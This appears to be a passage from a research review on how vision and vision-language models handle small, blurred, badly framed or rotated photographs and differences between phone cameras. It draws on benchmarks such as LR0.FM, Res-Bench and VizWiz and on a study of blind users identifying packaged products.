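Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, tested 66 variants of ten image-text models, including CLIP, on very small images. The 15 datasets included ImageNet, four related datasets, and collections of pets, food, aircraft, textures and satellite images. The researchers reduced each image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side, then enlarged it to the model's normal input size. The models had not been trained on these datasets. Each model picked the label whose text, such as "a photo of a cat", had the vector most similar to the image's.

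Accuracy began to slip at about 64 pixels and fell steeply below 32. The table gives the average over the 15 datasets for one mid-sized model, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16:

| Image reduced to | Accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not reduced (224 pixels) | 69.6% | – |
| 128 pixels | 68.8% | 0.8 |
| 64 pixels | 65.2% | 4.4 |
| 32 pixels | 53.5% | 16.1 |
| 16 pixels | 28.1% | 41.5 |

Many of the errors were near misses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle. At 16 pixels, the same model identified the correct pet breed 51.8 percent of the time, but the correct breed was among its top five guesses 84.7 percent of the time. Pathak and colleagues compared the network's internal features for small and full-size images. The early layers differed most, which fits the smooth-patch explanation. The researchers' own remedy, LR-TK0, adds trained corrections starting from the first layers.

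Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy, but architecture mattered too. At 32 pixels, CLIP's transformer with 150 million parameters kept 53 percent of its clean accuracy, and the one with 428 million kept 63 percent. A CLIP model of the older ResNet design kept only 44 percent, despite having 623 million parameters. A version of the 428-million-parameter transformer with a 336-pixel input kept 61 percent, slightly less than the 224-pixel version. Pathak and colleagues found the same tendency in other models with larger inputs, and think the likely cause is that images have to be enlarged more to fit those inputs.

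The amount of training data did not reliably predict how well a model handled low resolution. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, did worse than several models trained on far fewer, and models trained on DataComp-1B generally beat those trained on the larger LAION-2B. Pathak and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but they did not analyse the training sets, so the difference they attribute to quality remains unexplained. DataComp's resemblance to ImageNet may account for part of it, since five of the 15 test sets are ImageNet or datasets related to it.

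### Relative robustness of models that guess

Relative robustness is accuracy under the changed condition divided by clean accuracy, so it can be high for a model that was guessing all along. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a version of ALBEF trained on 4 million pairs and tested on the Aircraft dataset. The dataset has 100 types of aircraft, so a random guess is right 1 percent of the time. ALBEF identifies 2.7 percent of the full-size pictures and 1.0 percent of the 16-pixel ones, which gives it a relative robustness of 37 percent even though it does no better than chance at 16 pixels.

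Their correction shrinks the score when clean accuracy is close to chance. For a dataset with C classes:

Relative robustness: γ = A_small / A_clean

Margin over chance: E = A_clean − 1/C

Corrected robustness: Γ = γ · (1 − e^(−200·E²))

For ALBEF, E is 0.017 and the term in brackets is 0.056, so the score falls from 37 percent to 2.1 percent. For a model with 70 percent clean accuracy on the same dataset, the term is almost 1, so the score barely changes.

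The formula depends on a constant, 200, that Pathak and colleagues chose as a compromise between 100 and 500. It also gives some weak models good scores. Another ALBEF model, trained on 14 million pairs, has a clean accuracy of 17.4 percent on EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten classes, and 17.3 percent at 16 pixels. Its corrected score is 66 percent, though the model beats chance by only about 7 points. Any such ratio should therefore be reported with clean accuracy and the chance level.

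The choice of formula also affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) makes models less robust. Pathak and colleagues base this finding on results from ALBEF and a similar model, BLIP, mainly on the EuroSAT and Aircraft datasets. On Aircraft at 16 pixels, the ALBEF model trained on 14 million image-text pairs has a relative robustness of 34 percent, and its two fine-tuned versions have 27 and 32 percent. After the correction, the fine-tuned versions are more robust than the original, at 11 percent each compared with 4 percent. All three models identify fewer than 7 percent of the aircraft in full-size images, so neither comparison is good evidence about fine-tuning.

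Pathak and colleagues combined the scores from the datasets using a weighted average instead of a simple one. The ranking by simple average matched the ranking on ImageNet almost exactly (a correlation of 0.99) but correlated only weakly with the ranking on EuroSAT (0.26). They weighted EuroSAT about six times as heavily as ImageNet, so the combined score is a poor guide to performance on everyday photographs.

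### Vision-language models on small images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Res-Bench*, put 1,200 questions to eight VLMs with each image at 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. They had discarded questions that two strong models could both answer without the image. Four of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored as follows (percent correct):

| Model | 112 | 224 | 448 | 896 | 1,344 |
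|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

These averages combine tasks that resolution affects very differently. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each kind of question. For reading text, the line rises from about 30 percent at 112 pixels to 76 percent at 1,344. For questions about the general content of a picture, it rises only from 72 to 74 percent over the same range.

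Li and colleagues also report widespread instability, which they measure by adding up the changes in accuracy from each image size to the next, whether up or down. This sum counts steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never lost accuracy as the images grew, yet its total is 22.2 points, the same as its overall gain. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest total, 29.9 points, but 23.7 of those are its net gain. Its accuracy fell at two steps, by 2.1 and 1.0 points, which could be chance with 1,200 questions.

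Qwen2.5-VL probably scored low at 112 pixels because it processes images at close to their original size, so a small file produces few tokens. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), its accuracy fell to 8.68 percent at 64 by 64 pixels, while the accuracy of Llama 3.2, which uses a fixed input size, declined more gradually. Enlarging the file would give a model like Qwen2.5-VL more tokens, but enlargement does not always help. When Schild and de Melo enlarged the images for 1,000 questions by factors of 1.5 to 6, several models improved at 1.5 and then declined, and others declined from the start. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also found large drops in performance from resampling.

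Moderate shrinking often has little effect on accuracy. In *VisualDeltas* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed near 67 percent accuracy down to 40 percent of the original resolution, then fell to 56.5 percent at one fifth and 33.4 percent at one tenth. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three VLMs on a much harder task, converting optimization problems shown in images into formal ones. Average accuracy was 16.1 percent at full size, 15.6 percent at 0.6 times the original width and height, and 2.4 percent at 0.2 times. These fractions apply only to the images in each test, because the number of pixels left on the important detail also depends on the image's original size.

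### A 30-pixel letter in a phone photograph

A typical 12-megapixel phone photograph measures 4,032 by 3,024 pixels. If an A4 page fills the frame, a capital letter in 9-point print is about 30 pixels tall. Shrinking the photograph to 1,568 pixels on its long edge reduces every length to 39% of the original, which leaves the letter about 12 pixels tall.

Claude models before version 4.7 have a token limit as well as that long-edge limit, and for ordinary photographs the token limit is the one that matters. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, these models accept at most 1,568 tokens per image, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A picture of 1,568 by 1,176 pixels would need 56 × 42, or 2,352, tokens, so the system shrinks the photograph further, to about 1,269 by 952 pixels, which reduces the letter to 9 pixels.

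Anthropic's *Vision* gives higher limits for Claude 4.7 and later. OpenAI's developer guide says that GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at full size by default, but rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* gives Gemini 3 and 4 a default of 1,120 tokens per image, without saying how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, checked the services' rules in November 2026 and estimated the missing figure for Gemini from what the model could read. For the 12-megapixel photograph, the limits work out as follows:

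| Model and setting | Limit | Long side received (pixels) | 30-pixel letter becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | short side of 768 pixels | 1,024 | 8 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,568 tokens | 1,269 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 2,500 patches | 1,824 | 14 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 tokens | 2,212 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 | about 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 30,000 patches | 4,032 | 30 |
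| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | 4,032 | 30 |

These rules apply to developers, and an app may shrink a photograph before sending it. Larger files can fail altogether. A 48-megapixel phone photograph of 8,064 by 6,048 pixels needs 47,628 patches, which is more than OpenAI's default allows, and exceeds Anthropic's maximum of 8,000 pixels a side.

Vohra and Xu then measured how small text can be before a model misreads it. They printed random five-character codes in black on a white label, ringed it in red, and placed it on plain grey images of four sizes. The table gives the height of a capital letter, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half the codes correctly:

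| Model and setting | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same limit as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

All the models can comfortably read the 30-pixel letter, at least in clean, level print. Shrinking explains most of the increase in required letter size from left to right. Claude's newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones, and with the newer limits Haiku could read letters 1.73 times smaller on the largest image. Shrinking does not explain Qwen's results, because Qwen receives the three smaller images at full size and still needed larger letters as the image grew.

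### Small subjects in large photographs

An object usually needs more pixels than a printed letter. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, including everyday scenes and aerial views. They sent each photograph whole, then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for the Claude and Gemini models. On photographs that Claude would have shrunk, the tiles added 17 points for both Haiku and Sonnet. On photographs it received at full resolution, they added 12 points for Haiku and 5 for Sonnet, so a subject can be too small even without shrinking. OpenAI's default rejected the photographs for 215 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0 percent on the accepted questions but 50.7 percent overall, because the rejected ones counted as wrong.

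Shi and colleagues explain such failures by the number of tokens that an object spans:

S = m · s / t

Here m is the object's size in the original (the square root of its width times its height), s is the factor by which the system shrinks the image, and t is the width of a token in pixels. In the researchers' tests, the S at which a model found half the objects ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. The researchers recommend an S of at least 1.5. When a model receives a whole image of W by H pixels within a budget of N tokens, S can be at most m · √(N / (W · H)). For the 12-megapixel photograph, an object must therefore be at least 76 pixels across to reach 1.5 with Claude's newer budget, and 132 pixels with the older one. Because of the square root, doubling the budget raises the maximum S by only 41 percent.

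Clutter is a separate problem from low resolution. On 14 architectural drawings, GPT-5.6 found 77 percent of the target symbols when Shi and colleagues sent one tile per request, but 47 percent when they sent eight tiles of the same scale per request. Sending whole drawings through the model's high-resolution mode gave each symbol more tokens but reduced F1, a score that combines missed and false detections, from 0.89 to 0.33. Drawings are denser than most photographs, though a photograph of a full supermarket shelf may be nearly as dense.

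## Blur, framing and rotation in photographs by ordinary users

A photograph with enough light and resolution can still be hard to read because the camera moved, part of the subject was out of frame or the phone was held sideways. Most of the evidence on these faults comes from photographs taken by blind people, who often take a picture to find out what something is and cannot check the result on the screen.

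### What each fault does to the picture

Blur mixes light from neighbouring points of the scene. A lens that misses focus spreads each point into a small disc, and movement of the phone or subject during the exposure smears each point along a line. *CLEAR* (2026) simulates both, with a symmetric spread for focus and a line at a random angle for motion. The angle of the line determines which details are lost. A horizontal smear 8 pixels long replaces each pixel with the average of 8 adjacent pixels in its row, so vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels become an even grey, while horizontal stripes stay sharp. On a food packet, such a smear can erase the upright strokes of the small print and leave a large logo legible. Motion blur is worse in dim rooms, where the camera needs a longer exposure.

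A badly framed photograph has no pixels for whatever lies outside its edge, so sharpening or enlarging it cannot recover the missing part. The model has to guess that part from what remains, as a person would guess "Tide" from "Tid". A finger over the lens hides part of the scene in the same way. Glare from a glossy packet pushes pixels to the maximum value of 255, turning the print and the paper around it the same white.

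Unlike blur or poor framing, rotation doesn't remove any information from a photograph. A quarter turn moves the pixels without changing their values. A person can tilt their head or turn the phone to read sideways letters, but a network that learned mostly from upright pictures may not recognise them.

### VizWiz

VizWiz began as a phone app. Blind users photographed something, usually asked a question aloud, and typically waited nearly two minutes for a remote worker to reply. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) turned these requests into the first public vision dataset to originate from blind people. The dataset now has more than 31,000 questions, according to *OccamToken* (2026). Each question has ten crowdsourced answers, and "unanswerable" is a permitted answer.

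Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, measured how common each fault is. They showed each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs to five crowdworkers, who either wrote a caption or marked the content as unrecognisable, and then ticked any faults they saw. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it.

| Label | Share of photographs | Share of these that were unrecognisable |
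|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 26% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Finger or other obstruction | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No fault | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| All photographs | 100% | 14.8% |

The 19 and 26 percent are calculated from other figures in the paper. For example, 14.8 percent of all the photographs were unrecognisable, 41.0 percent were blurred, and 71.0 percent of the unrecognisable ones were blurred, so 0.710 × 0.148 / 0.410, or 26 percent, of the blurred photographs were unrecognisable. The first column adds up to more than 100 percent because many photographs have several faults and two workers may see no fault where two others see one.

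Most photographs with the three common faults are therefore still readable to a person. Rotation looks especially harmless here, partly because the workers had a button for turning the picture. Darkness, glare and fingers are rarer but make photographs harder to read. Even a recognisable photograph may not contain the answer to the question. People judged 28.7 percent of the questions unanswerable, and about 70 percent of those came with a recognisable photograph. These photographs often left out the part needed to answer the question.

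Sighted people can see the screen, so they presumably cut off fewer subjects, but their photographs often have faults too. For *SnapBench*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 photographs that people had sent with a question to a Tencent search service. Automated checks found a fault in 58.2 percent of them. Blur, poor light or compression affected 38.4 percent of the photographs, missing content 24.6 percent, and rotation or other geometric distortion 8.7 percent. The paper describes checks only for sharpness, brightness and compression, so the figures for missing content and rotation are less certain.

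Dataset makers usually filtered out blurred, badly framed and rotated photographs, and many never reached the web because, as Chiu and colleagues point out, people share pictures that they think are good enough. Filtering can also save money and time. The VizWiz project spent $3,829 and 379 hours of work captioning unrecognisable photographs. That justifies dropping pictures that people can't recognise, but a filter on visible quality also drops blurred and sideways pictures that people can still recognise.

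Even research on blind people's photographs has often left out the worst ones, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Their study, presented in April at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, focuses on those photographs and combines a survey with a test of four vision-language models.

### A survey of 86 blind and low-vision people

The survey ran in March 2025. Its 86 respondents were adults in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images, most often through the apps Be My AI and Seeing AI. About three quarters used AI at least weekly to identify packaged products. Sixty-nine percent relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to read food labels. More than 45 percent did the same for medicine labels, although several of the tools carry warnings against it.

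Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Most people needed two or three attempts, and nearly half needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. They thought framing and blur harmed the descriptions most (3.54 and 3.50 on a scale of 1 to 4) and rotation harmed them least (3.13), though 15 people were unsure about rotation. Only six were very or extremely confident that they could tell why a photograph was not good enough. More than 80 percent of respondents had a university degree, and many probably came through the mailing lists of national blindness organisations, so other blind users may find the tools even harder to use.

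### Testing four models on 1,859 product photographs

Garg and colleagues built their test from 23,431 photographs in the VizWiz captioning collection (*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, 2020). They kept photographs that at least three of five crowdworkers had been able to caption and that showed a single packaged product, then dropped any whose product they could not identify with certainty. This left 729 photographs without faults and 1,130 in which at least four workers had agreed on the same fault. Four researchers spent more than three months reviewing the pictures and recording each item's product type, brand and variety, such as cereal, Kellogg's and Corn Pops.

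GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B each wrote one caption per photograph. The researchers marked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them or which faults the workers had reported. A caption was correct only if it gave all three details and contained no serious error. Automatic scores mostly compare wording, so a caption can score well even if one wrong word changes the product. On a shared sample of 200 captions, the four markers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

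| Faults | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
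| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Several (total) | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers could identify every one of these products, although they sometimes searched online to confirm one. GPT-4.1 still got a quarter of the faulty photographs wrong, and almost a third of those with several faults. Lack of product knowledge cannot be the main reason, because it named nearly everything in the good photographs. Garg and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included too few blurred pictures, but they did not test this.

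Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance. For example, GPT-4.1 appears to do six points worse on photographs with blur and rotation than on those with all three faults, but these groups contain only 75 and 132 photographs. The good and bad photographs also show different products, so some of the 24-point drop could come from harder products rather than the faults.

### The regression

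To separate the faults, Garg and colleagues fitted logistic regressions. In the version for a single model, p is the probability of a correct caption and each fault is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · blur + b₂ · framing + b₃ · rotation + terms for combinations

In the regression on all the captions, blur lowered the odds of a correct caption by 88.3 percent, bad framing by 84.5 percent and rotation by 79.5 percent. Accuracy falls less than these figures suggest, because when it starts near 100 percent, even a small drop in accuracy is a large drop in the odds. For GPT-4.1 alone, the intercept b₀ is 4.11, which corresponds to an accuracy of 98.4 percent. Blur subtracts 2.78, which lowers the odds by 93.8 percent but the accuracy by only 19 percentage points, to 79.0 percent.

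The same scale affects what the regression implies about several faults at once. By the regression's estimates, GPT-4.1 loses another 9 to 13 percentage points when blur is added to bad framing or the reverse, although Garg and colleagues conclude from the positive combination terms for pairs of faults that further damage makes little difference once a picture is bad enough. The estimated loss is 19 points for blur alone, 15 for bad framing alone and 28 for both together.

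The most harmful fault also differed between models. Blur did the most harm to GPT-4.1 and Llama, while bad framing was slightly worse than blur for Gemini. Molmo did worst with rotation, the fault that removes no information, and identified only 19 of the 55 products whose photographs were rotated but had no other fault. Someone who uses an app built on Molmo would gain a lot from software that turns the picture upright first.

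### Curved labels and panels of text

Survey respondents complained about cans and bottles, whose labels curve out of sight, but curved labels did not measurably reduce accuracy in the test. GPT-4.1 identified 98.8 percent of the products with curved labels in good photographs and 77.1 percent in faulty ones, compared with 98.3 and 73.9 percent of products with neither a curved label nor a large panel of text. The test may differ from the survey because it scored only product, brand and variety, which are usually on the front. Respondents were also trying to read text that continues around the side, such as the instructions on a bottle of eye drops.

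Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, lowered the odds of a correct caption by 43.5 percent in the pooled regression. Much of this effect came from Molmo, whose accuracy on good photographs fell from 87.4 to 73.3 percent when a panel was present, though only 30 good photographs had one. It once read "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. A panel could help in badly framed pictures, since a description of the contents may identify a meal whose name is out of view. Three of the models did worse on good photographs with both a curved label and a text panel, but only nine photographs had both.

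### Errors that a blind user cannot check

The most common error respondents encountered was an accurate description that left out something essential, usually the brand, variety or ingredients. One person learned that a can held beans but not which kind. Another wanted to know whether a packet contained pork chops or neck bones and heard only that it was meat.

Wrong answers were less frequent but more dangerous. An app identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. Another named medicines that didn't match the packet. Nearly right answers are especially hard to catch, because the can feels the same and the description sounds plausible. One respondent learned that a lotion had been misidentified only when someone mentioned the white film on the respondent's skin. More than half of the respondents rarely or never asked a sighted person to verify a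 product description.

The models in the test often guessed a well-known brand when details were missing or unclear. One photograph showed a blue 12-pack of Sprite Zero with "zero" in view and "Sprite" cut off. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three called it Pepsi. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole strawberries in syrup. Molmo mistook the lid of a lemon tea pod for Land O'Lakes butter and gave a long transcription of text that wasn't there, including the company's town and postcode.

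Some of this confidence came from the prompt, which barred the models from mentioning blur or saying that an object was only partly visible. The test therefore cannot measure how often they would otherwise have warned the user or asked for another photograph.

Asking a second model to check the answer is not yet dependable. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 12 kinds of error in correct answers about video clips and asked models to name the kind, with two guesses allowed. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.6 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.9 percent. Both were particularly weak at noticing when an answer left out visible evidence or should have asked for clarification.

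### The case for tests built around disabled users

The title of Garg and colleagues' paper comes from a respondent who blamed the errors on models "trained by non-disabled people". The researchers argue that designers of a test for disabled users should choose tasks those users actually do, keep the photographs they actually take, and test the models behind their apps. They also argue that an answer should count as correct only if it contains what the user needs to know. Sighted crowdworkers, who usually write the reference answers, may not know which details those are. The researchers object to leaving the problem to the photographer, since some respondents have physical disabilities that make it hard to hold a phone steady.

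Molmo is slightly ahead of Llama on good photographs but eight points behind on faulty ones. A developer who compared these two open models only on good photographs would pick the wrong one for blind users. GPT-4.1's lead over Molmo grows from 12 points on good photographs to 39 on faulty ones.

The test only partly meets these standards. Respondents wanted expiry dates and ingredients, but the test leaves them out because the researchers could not record them reliably from the photographs. Most of the products are American. All the researchers are sighted, and they give this as a reason for starting with the survey.

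### Evidence on models from 2026

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. Several now accept much larger images, which should help with small print but not when a brand name is outside the frame. No comparable breakdown by fault appears to exist for the leading models of late 2026. Researchers still use the VizWiz questions. *HalluPrism* (2026), for instance, uses 4,319 of them to study how models' uncertainty relates to their errors. High scores on these questions should be treated with some caution, since the photographs have been public for years and a new model may have trained on them.

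Results from other kinds of image are only a rough guide to performance on amateur photographs. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave exact answers for 167 of 170 diagrams, both with sharp images and with the strongest artificial blur. However, the lines of a diagram may stay legible under blur that would make the small print on a packet unreadable.

In a test closer to everyday use, Chen and colleagues evaluated 16 models, some from 2026, that search a collection for pictures of the photographed object instead of writing answers. On 200 real uploads, the share of correct first results was on average 12.4 percentage points lower when content was missing and 9.8 points lower when photos had blur, poor light or similar faults. The uploads have no faultless versions for comparison, so harder subjects may account for part of both drops.

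## Differences between phone cameras

Photographs of the same can of soup taken on two phones may have different pixels, even when both are well lit, in focus and upright, because the phones have different lenses, sensors and image-processing software. The photographs may look alike to a person, yet a classifier may name the can correctly in only one of them.

### From sensor readings to a finished photograph

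Many phones start capturing before the user presses the button. Delbracio and colleagues describe a camera app that keeps a rolling store of recent frames, picks a base frame from near the moment of the press, and merges the frames around it. Averaging eight perfectly aligned frames would cut random noise by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. HDR+, a method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, compares the frames tile by tile because hands shake and subjects move. It averages the tiles that match the base frame and keeps mostly the base frame elsewhere, so one photograph can have both smooth and noisy patches.

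The phone then interpolates the missing colours, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimates. Many makers' demosaicing programs also sharpen the picture and remove some noise.

White balance compensates for the colour of the light. The phone estimates how strongly the light registers in red, green and blue, and divides each channel by its estimate. Suppose two phones both record a white wall under a warm lamp as red 200, green 160 and blue 80. If one estimates the light as 1.25, 1 and 0.5, it gets 160 in every channel, which is a neutral grey. If the other estimates it as 1.1, 1 and 0.7, it gets 182, 160 and 114, and the wall still looks yellowish.

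The phone then adjusts colour and contrast, removes more noise, and sharpens the picture by raising the contrast at edges. Strong sharpening can leave outlines around objects. Finally, the phone compresses the picture as a JPEG or in the newer HEIF format.

Much of the difference between phone cameras is a matter of taste. Two makers can buy the same processing chip and tune it to give different pictures. According to Delbracio and colleagues, makers may even sell the same camera with more vivid colour settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

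Some newer phones also add detail that the sensor never recorded. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a zoomed licence plate on which generative software turned an R into an A and an M into an N. A model could read the altered plate perfectly and still give the wrong number. In another example, brightening a night photograph made a QR code unreadable. The researchers, several of them at Samsung, propose storing 180 kilobytes of extra data in each file so that software can recover the picture as it was before the generative step. They don't measure how often phones make such errors, and their zoom experiments used published enlargement programs instead of a phone's own.

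### Five phones in front of a screen

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic measurement of how differences between phone cameras affect a classifier. The researchers mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed them from five angles. One small classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled all the photographs, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

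The classifier's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59 and 64 percent, but for 14 to 17 percent of the pictures it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues called this instability.

A small example shows how similar accuracy can hide disagreement. Suppose two phones photograph the same 100 objects:

| | Right on phone B | Wrong on phone B |
|---|---|---|
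| Right on phone A | 54 | 8 |
| Wrong on phone A | 8 | 30 |

Both phones score 62 percent, but the classifier is right on only one of them for 16 objects, so instability is 16 percent. For two phones:

Instability = accuracy on A + accuracy on B − 2 × share right on both

With 62 percent accuracy on each phone, instability could be anywhere from 0 to 76 percent. A developer therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether changing phones will change the answers.

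Some of the disagreement would occur even with a single phone. An untouched Galaxy S10 photographed a water bottle twice, a second apart, and the classifier labelled one photograph "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But instability was much lower between photographs from one phone than between photographs from different phones. The five phones shared a mount but had slightly different viewpoints, so differences in framing probably contributed to the disagreement between phones.

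### Compression, file format and processing

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues took raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung and varied one step at a time. Phones do not give access to their full image processing, so they converted the raw files with two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two phones' ISPs. In a separate test, they ran the classifier on the same image files on five phones.

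| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Raw conversion (ImageMagick, Photoshop) | 2 | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not reported | 0.64% |

These percentages can't be added together, because the same picture can be unstable in several tests. The classifier's answers also have more chances to differ when more versions of a picture are compared, which makes the result for raw conversion more striking, since it comes from only two versions. By the formula above, the classifier labeled about 9.5 percent of the pictures correctly only when ImageMagick converted them, and 4.7 percent only when Photoshop did. Two phones' own processing could differ by more or less than these programs do.

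The processors seem to have made no difference. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave one set of results, and the Samsung, Google and Sony phones gave another. The two groups decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. With PNG files, all five phones gave the same results.

### Training a classifier to agree with itself

Cidon and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on pairs of images to make it less sensitive to the phone. The first image in each pair, x, was a Samsung photograph. The second, x′, was an iPhone photograph or an altered copy of the first. The training loss had two parts:

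L = L₀(x) + α · Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ penalises a wrong label, Lₛ penalises a difference between the classifier's responses to the two images, and α sets the balance. The researchers measured that difference either in the network's internal features or in its output probabilities. Instability between the Samsung and the iPhone after training was as follows:

| Second image in the pair | Comparing features | Comparing probabilities |
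|---|---|---|
| iPhone photograph of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of 10 iPhone photographs per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Copy with altered colour, contrast, brightness and compression | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Copy with random noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |

The researchers report that their best result reduced instability by about 75 percent, which implies that it was about 15.6 percent before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs alone lowered it to 7.22 percent, so the paired images account for only about 3 points of the nearly 12-point reduction. The best result also used both phones in training and testing, so it does not show what would happen with a third. The altered copies are more useful for a developer who can't collect photographs from every phone, because they need no new photographs and still lowered instability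 to 4.52 percent.

Two other remedies leave the classifier unchanged. Saving raw files on two of the phones and converting them with the same program reduced instability by 11.5 percent on average, but the other three phones could not save raw files. Counting an answer as correct if it was among the classifier's top three guesses raised accuracy and lowered instability, each by about 30 percent. That may suit a search tool, but the user must still choose among the guesses.

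### Training on one phone and testing on another

A classifier trained on only one phone's photographs can lose much more accuracy. For *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) used nine phones from Samsung, LG and Google to photograph a monitor showing pictures from 12 ImageNet categories. They trained a classifier on each phone's photographs and tested it on those from the other eight. Accuracy fell in all 72 combinations, by 19.4 percent on average. The losses ranged from 1.0 percent (trained on a Pixel 2, tested on a Pixel 5) to 50.7 percent (trained on a Galaxy S9, tested on a Galaxy S22).

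Mixing phones in the training data did not remove the gap when some phones were much more common than others. With a mix based on market share, accuracy on the seven rarer phones was 3.2 to 16.9 percent lower than on the two most common.

Kim and colleagues also changed the processing one step at a time. Leaving out white balance lowered accuracy by 56.0 percent, and leaving out tone adjustment lowered it by 49.2 percent. All ordinary phone photographs go through both steps, so these figures show which steps matter most, not how much two phones differ. Training and testing on unprocessed raw data increased the loss of accuracy between phones, whereas Cidon and colleagues had found a small benefit from raw files. The results probably differ because Cidon and colleagues converted the files with the same program, while Kim and colleagues left the differences between sensors uncorrected.

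### Recent tests of recognition and measurement

Two 2026 studies of real objects found that the choice of phone had little effect. For *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) photographed household and medical waste in Bangladesh. Accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between two phones for 11 of the 13 classes they could compare. They attribute the larger gaps in the other two classes to objects that were harder to classify. More than nine in ten of their photographs came from two closely related Samsung models, so this was a mild test of differences between phones.

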